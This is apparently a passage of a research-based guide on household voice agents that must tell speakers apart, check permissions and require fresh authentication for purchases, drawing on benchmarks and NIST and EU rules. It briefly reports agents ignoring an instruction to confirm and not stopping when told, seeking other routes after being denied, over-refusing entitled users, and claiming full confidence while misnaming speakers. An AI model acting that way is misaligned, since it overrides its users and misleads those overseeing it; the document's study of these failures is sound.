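Transcripts did help some models with other scenes. In scenes about permission and secrets, they raised the pass rate of Gemma 4-12B, a small open-weight model, by 42 to 47 percentage points, to about 85%. The two Gemini models gained at most 10.4 points and still failed 10% to 22% of these scenes. Weaker models mostly had trouble identifying who said what from the audio, while stronger ones sometimes identified the speaker correctly but still made the wrong decision.

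Leo may not have been talking to the agent at all. In English tests where nobody had yet addressed the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro replied 21.5% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 48.2%.

The direction a speaker is facing can help an agent tell whom they are talking to. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, simulated two people sharing a virtual room with an agent. When a remark's wording didn't show whom it was meant for, one model identified the listener correctly 56% of the time. Given the speaker's direction as well, it was right 99.5% of the time when the speaker faced the intended listener. But when the speaker faced the other way, the added information lowered its accuracy from 55% to 9.2%. People who are cooking often talk without looking up from the stove, so an agent with a camera shouldn't rely on this cue alone.

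### Whose name goes on the tool call

An agent that understands the conversation still has to tell the shopping service who is asking. In one design, the language model fills in the speaker's name, as it does the product and quantity. In another, separate software adds the name identified by the voice match, and the model can't change it.

The first design has a weakness: the shopping service can check the named person's permission without checking that this person spoke. If the model wrongly names Ana as the speaker, a $280 purchase will pass the check because Ana is allowed to spend that much.

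Separate software avoids this, but it needs a rule for conversations with more than one speaker. The table applies four possible rules to the headphones, assuming Ana has confirmed the $280 pair and a guest may not buy anything.

| Whose name goes on the order | Result after "make it two" |
|---|---|
| Whoever started the conversation | Two pairs for $560, both credited to Ana |
| Whoever spoke last | No headphones, although Ana asked for a pair |
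| Whoever the language model names | Depends on the model |
| Each detail carries the name of the person who asked for it | One pair for Ana, and a question about the second |

To apply the last rule, the model could tag each detail with the remark it came from, and the software could look up that remark's voice label. The model might still pick the wrong remark, but it couldn't make up a speaker. This is a suggestion that nobody seems to have tested with families.

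### What happened in 800 simulated conversations

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test of agents that identify the speaker themselves. It has 100 scenarios, including shared timers, a shopping list and a changed order quantity, each run in eight versions for a total of 800 cases. The versions differ in group size, in whether people speak cleanly or with hesitations, and in how much clarifying the conversation requires.

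Each participant is played by a language model and has private goals, knowledge and permissions. Participants hear only what is said while they are present, and they react to the agent. If it refuses a request, for example, they may object, or someone with permission may step in. At the start, each participant gives their name, a code such as "p01", their role and what they may authorize. In 408 of the cases, the agent also has to use tools, and it must include in every tool call the code of the person whose request it is carrying out.

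A case counts as completed only if the agent handles every participant's request correctly (which can mean refusing it), reveals nothing private and leaves the records in the right state.

Lin and colleagues tested 13 voice agents, four of them with tools. GPT-Realtime-2 completed the most cases with tools, at 65.44%. Depending on the agent, between 21.81% and 71.81% of these conversations contained at least one tool call that was unauthorized or made in the wrong person's name. They then counted only the completed cases without any such call.

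| Agent | Cases completed | Completed without such a call | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 65.4% | 52.5% | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 65.0% | 46.8% | 18.2 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 57.6% | 46.6% | 11.0 |
| Seeduplex 3.0 | 50.0% | 26.0% | 24.0 |

The stricter count also excludes cases in which the software blocked the bad call, so some of the excluded cases caused no harm. Still, a company that looked only at the first column would think GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.8 Live were about equally good, and would miss many orders that were correct except for being placed under the wrong name. In Ana's house, such an order might deliver the right headphones but record the wrong buyer.

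In the 392 cases without tools, Grok Voice 3.0 scored highest, at 62.24%, and none of the eight open-weight models reached 20%. Those eight still scored 76% to 87% on respecting permissions and privacy, partly because they repeatedly lost earlier details of the conversation, such as Ana's request, and so couldn't reveal them to Mia.

A restaurant conversation shows how the errors arise. Avery wants to split the bill equally, but Blake wants to pay only for an entrée and tea. Avery is allowed to look up the reservation, and Blake is allowed to change how the bill is split. The agent, Gemini 3.8 Live, tried to look up the reservation as Blake, and the software correctly blocked it. The agent then told Blake that it couldn't change the split either, and it never did, although Blake had permission to change it.

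Cameron, a restaurant server with no permission to use the tools, asked how many people a reservation was for. The agent mistook Cameron for Avery and submitted the lookup as Avery. The software allowed it because Avery had permission. Mia could learn about Ana's biopsy in the same way if she asked about Thursday and the agent mistook her for Ana.

After each remark, the agent also had to report who had spoken and how confident it was. It named the wrong speaker four times out of nine, but reported full confidence all nine times. If it had been set to ask a question only when unsure, it would never have asked one.

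The four agents that could use tools completed 20% to 29% fewer cases, in relative terms, with four to seven participants than with two or three. Every other system that completed any cases also did worse with the larger groups. Xiong and colleagues found no clear difference between two speakers and three, but μ-Bench puts those two sizes in the same category, so the findings don't conflict. Ana's household counts as a large group whenever all four family members are at home.

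### Correct names are not enough

Lin and colleagues also tested how much it would help a model to know for certain who was speaking. On the cases without tools, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best of the open-weight models, at first completed 19.39%. It completed 26.79% when they removed the overlaps, so that people spoke one at a time, and 29.60% when they then told it who was speaking, to whom, whose request it was and which task it belonged to. A structured summary of what each speaker wanted and was allowed to do raised the figure to 31.38%.

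The test used one fairly weak model without tools, so a stronger agent might benefit more from correct names. But the result is consistent with the Gemini models' errors on labeled transcripts, and it suggests that better voice matching alone wouldn't make an agent reliable with several people.

Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with written messages, where the sender's name was always correct. They tested how well 26 language models followed instructions from people with different levels of authority, guarded confidential information and arranged meetings. Conflicting instructions reduced accuracy for nearly all the models. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 86% to 62%.

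Models often protected confidential information less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% by the tenth. Some models protected privacy by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for privacy but only 60.4% for helping people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 scored well on both, with 98.1% for privacy and 92.9% for helping those people.

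The researchers gave four models a verified list of everyone's identity and authority, plus a procedure for settling conflicts. Two models improved, by 3.4 and 7.3 points, and the other two got worse, by 4.0 and 5.8. Success rose much more, by 15 to 32 points, when a single organizer answered for everyone in the meeting task, with the same calendars and constraints. Ana's family could already do this by agreeing on an order and having one person place it.

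*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) enforces access rules in software instead of relying on the language model to follow them. The software first looks up what each person may see. It then plans how to treat each request and has the model answer each person separately, without the other people's conversation histories. Finally, it searches every answer for confidential text and replaces the whole answer with a refusal if it finds any that the person may not see.

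They tested this on four models with the access-control and instruction tasks from Yang and colleagues. All four models reached a perfect privacy score of 1.000, up from 0.926 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's score for helping authorized people rose from 0.597 to 0.989. With the weakest model, a small GPT model, accuracy on compatible instructions rose from 42.2% to 91.2%. The system used many more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, but in the access-control test with DeepSeek it took 11% less time because it wrote the answers in parallel.

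The perfect privacy score shows only that no answer contained particular strings of text. The final check searches for those strings, and the test counts a leak only if one of them appears in an answer. If the protected text were "biopsy on Thursday", an answer saying that Ana "is having some tissue tested this week" would pass both. Giving separate answers seems to have made the agent more helpful, but the perfect privacy score depended on the final check, before which DeepSeek scored only 0.932.

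Fan and colleagues also assume that the system has already identified everyone correctly. If voice matching labels Mia as Ana, this kind of software will give Mia everything that Ana is allowed to see.

### Keeping memories apart

The speaker's name should also determine which memories the agent uses, so that Mia's diet doesn't end up in Ana's profile. The assistant built for *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate profile and conversation history for each person. When somebody speaks, it matches the voice and gives the language model only that person's memory.

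A test of AFA used 15 pairs of simulated users who took turns asking a total of 300 questions. It measured whether each answer matched the right person's profile better than the other person's, after allowing for the topic of the question. When the two users shared one history, 35.7% of answers matched the right person better, which is worse than chance. For example, a rock fan who asked about clothes got a suggestion of pastel hair, which came from the other user's chat about Easter. With separate memories, the figure rose to 60.3%, or 61.3% if AFA kept updating the profiles.

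The test always gave AFA the right person's memory, so recognition errors don't explain the remaining 39%. The researchers tested the voice matching separately on 50 recordings of five synthetic voices, and it made no mistakes. This is little evidence that it could tell a mother from her daughter. The researchers left the effect of recognition errors for later work. Such errors could be worse with separate memories than with a shared one, because an assistant that mistakes Mia for Ana would answer Mia using only Ana's history.

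AFA also creates a new user whenever it doesn't recognize a voice. If Ana has a cold, it might treat her as a new user with no history, and over time she could end up with several profiles. Dana would get a profile on her first visit, whether she wanted one or not. Homebot's "guest" label avoids both problems, although its separate memory for each member is only planned.

Family members need to share some of what they tell the agent. If Ana says that Leo is allergic to peanuts, the agent should take this into account when Ben orders a cake. Each memory therefore needs to record who said it, whom it is about and who may hear it. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks the agent to order a surprise gift for her daughter. If the daughter asks about the package, the agent must identify her as the one person it can't tell. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.4% of the scenes of this kind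 in English, but only 53.1% in Mandarin.

Giving the agent everyone's profile at once risks revealing one person's details to another. In the virtual-room study, Al-Ratrout and colleagues had one person ask about the other. With both profiles available, the answers were more often about the right person, but they also revealed more details that this person had never mentioned in the conversation. For one model, 45.3% of answers revealed such details. Instructing the agent to respect privacy reduced these disclosures, but the strictest version of the instruction made it refuse to repeat things that both people had already heard.

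### How far the simulations apply to a home

None of these studies used a real family. The voices in the spoken tests were synthetic, and a language model wrote what people said. In μ-Bench's restaurant case, every participant also introduced themselves for 12 to 20 seconds, which gives an agent far more speech to learn a voice from than a short phrase like "make it two". Real relatives would probably be harder to tell apart.

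In other ways, the tests are harder than a typical day in Ana's kitchen. The scenarios focus on conflicts and interruptions, whereas most household requests probably involve one person asking for something simple, such as turning on the lights. So the best agent's failure rate of about 35% in μ-Bench doesn't mean that a third of Ana's requests would go wrong. Comparisons between agents, or between small and large groups, are more likely to hold in real homes than any single percentage.

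### Settling Ana's order

Here is how an agent could handle the headphones if it kept a name with every remark:

| What happens | What the system records | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for the same headphones | One $280 pair, requested by Ana | Asks whether she means the $280 pair |
| Leo says "make it two" | A possible change, requested by a guest | Leaves the order at one pair and asks Ana whether she wants one or two |
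| Ana says nothing | No approval | Places no order |
| Leo says "two" | An answer from a guest | Asks Ana again |
| Ana says "one" | One pair, approved by Ana | Orders one pair |

If the agent's second question were "Two pairs for $560?" and Ana said no, it would be unclear whether she still wanted the first pair. Asking "One or two?" avoids this.

Answering the question also takes Ana only a few seconds, while a wrong guess could leave her with an unwanted $280 pair, so the agent should ask even if it is fairly sure that she wants two. The question will sometimes be unnecessary because the system failed to recognize Ana when she said "make it two" herself.

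If Leo wants his own pair, that is a separate order, and Ana's permission for her headphones doesn't cover it. The agent could save his request as a suggestion for Ana or Ben to approve later.

This procedure works only if the system identifies each speaker correctly. If Mia calls out "two" and the system mistakes her for Ana, the record will show that Ana approved both pairs. The permission check will also pass, because it relies on the same name.

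## Requiring fresh authentication for consequential actions

If the system mistakes Mia for Ana, every later check that uses the name will repeat the mistake. Fresh authentication avoids this by requiring new proof of identity, such as a fingerprint on Ana's phone, for a single action, even if the kitchen speaker is already signed in. But it interrupts people, who may learn to approve requests without reading them, and it shuts out anyone who can't supply the proof.

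### Why an old sign-in isn't enough

People want different rules for different actions, as He, Golla and colleagues (2018) found in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*. They asked 425 US adults about 22 functions of a connected home. Each participant considered one function and decided whether each of six people, including a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old and a babysitter, could use it always, sometimes or never. Averaged over the six, 59.7% of answers about ordering online were "never", compared with 32.5% for playing music. A voice assistant can do both, so one sign-in for the whole device can't match what people want.

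Almost everyone (94.7%) said they would never let the 8-year-old order online. For the 16-year-old, 73.7% said "sometimes" and 5.3% said "always". Only about 19 people answered for each function, so 5.3% is probably one person, but the gap between the two children is large. Among those who would never let the 8-year-old order, 79% said it would be a major inconvenience if a system allowed it by mistake.

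An old sign-in, like the one Ana made on her speaker two years ago, can't enforce such preferences. In July 2025, NIST published a new edition of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, which sets rules for US government services. Its chapter *Session Management* requires services to reauthenticate people periodically to confirm that they are still there. At the middle of three assurance levels, NIST recommends doing this at least every 24 hours and after an hour of inactivity.

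Amazon doesn't have to follow these guidelines, and a timer would work poorly on a shared speaker. Activity resets the one-hour limit, so Leo could keep Ana's session open by asking for songs. If Ana signed in at breakfast, Mia could shop on that sign-in until the next morning. Requiring fresh authentication for each consequential action prevents one person from acting on another's earlier sign-in, as children could when Apple allowed purchases for 15 minutes after a parent typed her password.

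The software that carries out the action has to enforce the check, because a language model may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Agents also look for another route when someone denies them permission, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. If Ana rejects an order at one store, her refusal should therefore cover the same purchase at other stores.

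The software also has to recognize which actions are consequential. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting, using the tools' descriptions. When the rule was to block a category, the system missed 14% of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. A company can avoid most of this uncertainty for its own store and door locks by labeling those actions by hand, but those labels won't cover new services that an agent finds on the web.

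### What a proof from Ana shows

Suppose Mia asks the kitchen speaker for the same headphones, the system mistakes her for Ana, and a prompt to approve a $280 order appears on Ana's phone. Ana assumes that Ben is replacing a lost pair and approves the order with her fingerprint, but this doesn't show that she was the one who asked for the headphones.

The company should record that Ana approved the order and, separately, that somebody at the kitchen speaker requested it. If it treats the fingerprint as confirmation that Ana was speaking, it may add Mia's recording to Ana's voiceprint, and Mia will pass as Ana more easily next time.

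A prompt can help Ana notice the mistake by including where and when the request was made, as in "Someone asked for this through the kitchen speaker at 4:10." A prompt that only reads "Confirm your order" suggests that the request was hers.

Some proofs of identity don't show that the person approved the action. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* uses the term "authentication intent" for an explicit response to each request. A phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so NIST requires a separate action, such as tapping a button. A kitchen display that accepted Ana's face as approval would have the same problem, because Ana might be chopping onions in front of it while Mia placed the order.

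Even a deliberate response can be forced. An abusive partner can demand Ana's passcode or press her finger to the sensor, and Mia could use Ana's finger while she is asleep. In *Exploring Authentication for Security-Sensitive Tasks on Smart Home Voice Assistants* (Ponticello, Fassl and Krombholz, 2021), one interviewee suggested a duress code, a second code that would start an emergency routine. This might help against a burglar, but it would probably help less against a partner who can see in the account's settings that the code exists.

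### Approving by habit

The largest figures on how people respond to agents' prompts come from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

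Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no files of their own at risk. Even so, approving about 86% of dangerous commands is a poor result, and other studies suggest similar problems. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. The paper interprets this mainly as habit, though the reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more.

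Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and traces 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Ana would have much the same problem if a prompt showed her a store's order number but not the word "headphones".

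Yan's experiment is closer to family life. In it, 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group approved or refused every action. A language model decided which actions to ask a second group about. The rest set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved an unrequested action when prompted.

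| Unrequested action | Prompts for everything | A model chose when to ask | People's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who chose "never" saw no prompts for that kind of action, so the last column leaves out some of the most cautious participants. When automatic blocks are also counted, people's own rules stopped 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% when people decided on every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 for spending, so most rules left the decision until the action came up.

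The group with its own rules saw only 10.9 prompts on average, instead of 18, but was no more careful with them. Reducing the number of prompts may therefore not be enough to make people read them. (Nobody was spending real money, and sessions of about 11 minutes were probably too short for much fatigue.)

What a prompt asks the user to approve may matter more. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single step. This may only be because plans need changing more often. But Ana might check one list of five orders in the evening more carefully than five separate prompts during the day, and an order for headphones can usually wait until the evening.

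Better proof of identity can't make up for careless approval. If Ana has her phone with probability a, approves a wrong order with probability u, and anyone else holding the phone passes the check with probability p, the chance that a wrong order goes through is:

au + (1 − a)p

Suppose Ana has the phone 95% of the time and approves a third of wrong orders, roughly the rate for the lounge pass. Mia has the phone the rest of the time and always passes the check because she knows the passcode. A wrong order then has about a 37% chance of being approved. Changing the passcode so that Mia never passes lowers that chance to 32%, while halving Ana's careless approvals lowers it to 21%.

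### People who can't give the proof

Answering a few prompts takes little time. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. Fetching a phone from another room takes longer, and one of the 16 Alexa users interviewed by Ponticello and colleagues said that confirming on another device would be "defeating the point of the Alexa". Many of the others preferred voice recognition because it takes no extra effort, although they found the current version unreliable.

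If only Ana can approve purchases, Ben has to ask his partner's permission to buy groceries. He and colleagues found that, on average across the 22 functions, 93.5% of the people they surveyed would always give a spouse access. Some worried about what a wrongful refusal would imply, and a typical answer was "I would not want my spouse to think I did not trust them." A better rule would let Ben prove who he is on his own phone, since the agent needs proof from someone with permission, not necessarily the account holder.

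Leo has no phone, and his fingerprint wouldn't give him permission to buy anything, so the agent can send his requests to a parent, as Apple's family accounts already do with children's purchases. This fits a finding by He and colleagues that 84.2% of the people they asked accepted online orders by people other than a spouse if the homeowner had explicitly agreed.

Dana's needs are more urgent, because she may have to order dressings or let a nurse in while Ana is in a meeting. He et al. point out that phone-based checks are inconvenient for temporary visitors, who have to install an app and wait for the owner to authorize them. Ana could authorize Dana's phone once, before Dana's first week, so that Dana can use it to spend up to $30 at the pharmacy during her visits.

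For some disabled people, the extra step can defeat the purpose of having a voice assistant. Ponticello and colleagues note that people with visual impairments, and people who can't read well, rely on these assistants for everyday computing. A silent prompt on a phone is little use to someone who can't see it or pick the phone up. NIST requires services that use biometrics to also offer a non-biometric alternative, but if that alternative is a passcode the whole family knows, it improves access while giving weaker proof of who is speaking. A button on a wristband could work for some people, and NIST accepts a button press as a way to show intent.

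Locks need particular care, because a wrongful refusal can leave someone outside. Of the people who would always let a given person set rules for a smart lock, 58.8% said a wrongful refusal would be a major inconvenience. Leo should have a key or a keypad code that doesn't depend on the agent.

### Which checks another family member could pass

NIST's biometric standards are a useful reference point, but they don't address resemblance between relatives. They allow at most one false match in 10,000 for people who make no effort to imitate the user. A system has to meet this limit for every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect its accuracy. Such groups are much broader than a pair like a mother and daughter, and there seems to be no good published rate for how often relatives pass each other's fingerprint or face checks.

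Repeated tries add to the risk. NIST allows five failed biometric attempts in a row, or ten if the system also checks for fakes, before it requires a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts. If Mia had a 1% chance of passing Ana's face check on each try, and the tries were independent, her chance of passing within five tries would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The real increase would probably be smaller because she would be using the same face each time.

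| Proof | Could Mia pass as Ana? | What would make it harder? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken code | Yes, once she has overheard it | A code that works only once |
| Voice match | Sometimes, without trying | Adding a different kind of proof |
| Face | Less easily, but the rate for relatives is unknown | A depth camera and a deliberate tap |
| Phone passcode | Yes, if she knows it | A passcode that Ana doesn't share |
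| Fingerprint | Probably not, unless the phone has her finger on record or accepts the passcode instead | Removing her finger and the passcode option |
| Passkey | Only if she can unlock a device that holds it | Keeping it off shared devices |
| "Approve" button on Ana's phone | Yes, if she has the phone unlocked | A new fingerprint for each approval |

The spoken code is the weakest of these within a family, because others can overhear it each time Ana uses it. One of the Alexa users said that children "soak everything up like a sponge" and could use the code to make transfers. Some were willing to tell their partner the code, and another expected people to reuse their debit card PIN. If Ana did that, Mia could overhear the code and learn Ana's debit card PIN as well as how to order headphones. But a code does prevent purchases that start with a misheard remark, since nobody says their code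 by accident in conversation.

A face check is harder for someone else to pass. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to accept the wrong person among twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Mia is Ana's 16-year-old daughter, so the warning doesn't cover her, but that doesn't show that Face ID would never accept her as Ana.

A passkey's security depends on the devices that hold it. NIST describes passkeys that users can copy to several devices for convenience. If Ana's passkey is also on the family tablet, and Mia knows the tablet's passcode, Mia may be able to approve an order as Ana without Ana's phone.

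Unlocking the phone shouldn't count as approval either. If it did, Ana could unlock her phone to show Mia a photo, and Mia could approve the headphones before giving it back. NIST requires a new biometric check for each authentication, normally separate from the one that unlocked the phone, although the same finger can be used for both.

The 2025 guidelines also rule out a common kind of phone confirmation, in which the user compares two codes and taps to approve. Attackers had learned to send repeated prompts until somebody approved one to make them stop. Users now have to transfer a code from one device to the other, and the code has to expire within 10 minutes. In Ana's kitchen, the speaker could read out six digits for her to type into her phone. If she were at the office, Mia couldn't wear her down with prompts, because Ana wouldn't hear the digits. But Ana also couldn't approve something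 Mia really needed unless Mia called her with the code. A family that wants to approve requests remotely might reasonably prefer a fingerprint and a limit of a few prompts a day.

### What speakers ask for today

Alexa's purchase controls rely mainly on a spoken code and voice matching, the two proofs that relatives pass most easily. NIST doesn't allow voice matching for authentication. Amazon says the recognized-voices setting doesn't cover digital purchases or payments through Amazon Pay. It also warns that its voice purchasing settings may not apply to an Alexa skill if a family has given its card details directly to the skill's developer.

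Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* describes a stricter option, turning off voice purchasing for everyone. This would stop Mia but also prevent Ana from reordering detergent while her hands are wet.

HomePod's authentication prompts on the user's iPhone are stronger evidence of identity than a spoken name, because anyone can begin a request to Siri with "This is" and a name. Apple doesn't list which requests trigger these prompts.

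Companies are also starting to use face recognition. Apple's HomeView display combines face matching with a recently unlocked iPhone or iPad, but if Ana has just used her phone in the next room, identification depends mostly on the face match. OpenAI is reportedly planning a speaker with a camera that would recognize faces to approve purchases. A face match alone would not show that the person in view meant to buy anything, so the speaker would still need a tap or a similar response.

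### Approvals tied to an amount and a payee

EU payment rules already require more than a general sign-in. The second Payment Services Directive requires "strong customer authentication" for most online payments, which means at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, has or is. For a remote payment, the proof must be tied to the amount and the payee. If Ana approves €280 for an electronics store, nobody can use the same approval to pay €400 or to pay a different store. The US has no general equivalent to these rules.

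Under the EU rules, banks may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last check pass €100 or there have been five in a row. Mia could therefore make several €25 purchases before the bank had to check again. The approval also doesn't have to name the product, so Ana might approve €280 for the store thinking she was paying for a coat.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. If the user is present, they see the final checkout and approve both the order and the payment. The merchant then checks that the signature came from the user, using either the user's own credential or a list of agent companies it trusts. If the merchant relies on the list, the proof seems only as reliable as the agent company's method of identifying who approved. If that company accepts any voice in the kitchen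 as Ana's, the mandate could have a valid signature even though someone else approved the order.

These standards are still developing. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, argues that current payment systems assume a human is at the checkout and offer limited support for evidence of what the user intended. In April 2026 the alliance announced that it would write standards for agents, starting from AP2 and a similar proposal by Mastercard (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes one working group that is developing ways for agents to authenticate and act with delegated authority, and another that covers payments.

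A signed mandate would give Ana much better evidence in a dispute than a log entry with her name on it. It would also make a false approval harder to contest. If Mia used the tablet's passcode to sign with Ana's passkey, Ana would have to explain a record that shows her approving the exact headphones and price.

### Instructions that run later

Suppose Ana tells the agent to buy the $280 headphones if the price falls below $150, and the price drops that far at 3 a.m. Waking her for a fingerprint would be unreasonable, and the offer may end before she gets up, so she should authenticate when she sets the limit. AP2 has a mode in which the user approves constraints and the agent later signs a purchase that fits them.

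By the time the price falls, Ana's proof and the sign-in on her speaker may both be weeks old. But her proof covers only one product up to a maximum price, while the sign-in covers anything anyone asks for. The agent may also hold an access token that lets it use Ana's store account while she is away. The token can remain valid long after she has left, and NIST says a service must not treat it as a sign that the user is present. The agent's permission to spend has to come from the terms Ana approved, not from the token.

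Those terms need to be complete. "Buy the headphones whenever they're under $150" could be read as permission to buy a new pair every week. Ana should approve the product, the maximum price including delivery, the quantity, the address and an end date. The agent should ask for new proof if anybody raises the price or quantity, extends the date or changes the address. Otherwise, after Ana sets a $150 limit, Mia could tell the kitchen speaker to raise it to $290. Lowering the limit or canceling needs no proof, but the agent should tell Ana in case Leo did it for fun.

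The EU has a comparable rule for subscriptions and other regular payments of the same amount to the same payee. Customers authenticate when they create or change the series, but not for each payment. A price-drop purchase doesn't fit that rule exactly, because neither the price nor the date is known in advance.

He et al. contrast a babysitter who unlocks the door from inside with one who sets a permanent rule to unlock it whenever anyone rings the bell. The rule is far more dangerous because it keeps working after she has gone home. Setting up a routine should therefore require at least as much proof of identity as the most consequential action in it.

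Yan's participants rarely gave standing permission, choosing "allow" for only 10 of 140 rules. But those rules covered whole categories, such as all spending. People may be more willing to approve a specific purchase in advance, such as one pair of headphones under $150, which leaves the agent much less to interpret.

### Notice, delay and undo

An agent can also act first and give the family a chance to object. It might place the $60 order, tell Ana at once and hold it for an hour before it becomes final. She has to do almost nothing if the order is right, and this method doesn't exclude anyone who can't use a fingerprint reader.

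The weakness of a notice is that the order goes through if Ana does nothing, whereas an unanswered approval prompt stops it. People who approve prompts without reading them will probably overlook notices too, and in the *Grube* case the confirmations went to an email address that the mother no longer used. Notices work best for orders that Ana can still return after the hour has passed.

How easily a customer can return a purchase depends on who sold it. Amazon's returns policy doesn't cover physical goods or services bought through another company's Alexa skill, such as a restaurant's, where the developer's policy applies. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action. In a household, whether an action can be undone could also determine which protection to use. A notice might be enough for a purchase with free returns for 30 days, while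 a final sale calls for a fingerprint.

A delay can also protect emails, if Ana has ten minutes to stop one that Mia sent in Ana's name. It can't help with a question about Ana's biopsy, because Mia can't unlearn the answer once she hears it. It also doesn't work for unlocking a door when someone outside needs to get in right away.

Notices can also reduce privacy. If Ana received one for every request, she would learn what Mia and Dana asked about. The agent should notify her only about requests that use her money, data or name.

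All of these safeguards depend on a record that the person who made the request can't erase. In a survey by He and colleagues, on average, 76.8% of participants would never let other people delete a smart lock's activity log, and only 68.4% would always let their spouse do so. Mia should be able to delete her own private questions, but deleting the record of an order on Ana's card should require Ana or Ben to authenticate.

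### The proof each action needs

The table applies this to Ana's household, where Ana and Ben may spend freely, Mia may spend up to $60 and Dana has a small pharmacy allowance. A family with an abusive member would need different rules, particularly about who receives the notices.

| Action | Proof | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Call for help | None | A trained agent answers |
| Play a song or switch on a light | None | Anyone can reverse it |
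| Save a food preference | Voice match | Without a match, save it under no name |
| Reorder the $60 headphones | Voice match with Ana, Ben or Mia | Notice to Ana and an hour to cancel |
| Order dressings within Dana's allowance | Dana's passkey on her own phone | Works only during her visits |
| Buy the $280 headphones or $400 of digital content | Fingerprint or passkey from Ana or Ben | Requests from anyone else wait for one of them |
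| Set up a price-drop purchase | The same, when setting the terms | New proof for any looser terms or a new address |
| Change delivery instructions | Fingerprint or passkey from whoever placed the order | Notice to that person |
| Send an email in Ana's name | Ana's fingerprint or passkey | Ten minutes to stop it |
| Read out Ana's messages or health notes | Ana's fingerprint, or a tap on her unlocked watch | Otherwise, offer to show them on her phone |
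| Unlock the front door through the agent | Fingerprint or passkey from a resident, or from Dana during her visits | A key or keypad code for Leo |
| Delete an order's record or let a new voice buy | Fingerprint or passkey from Ana or Ben | Notice to both |
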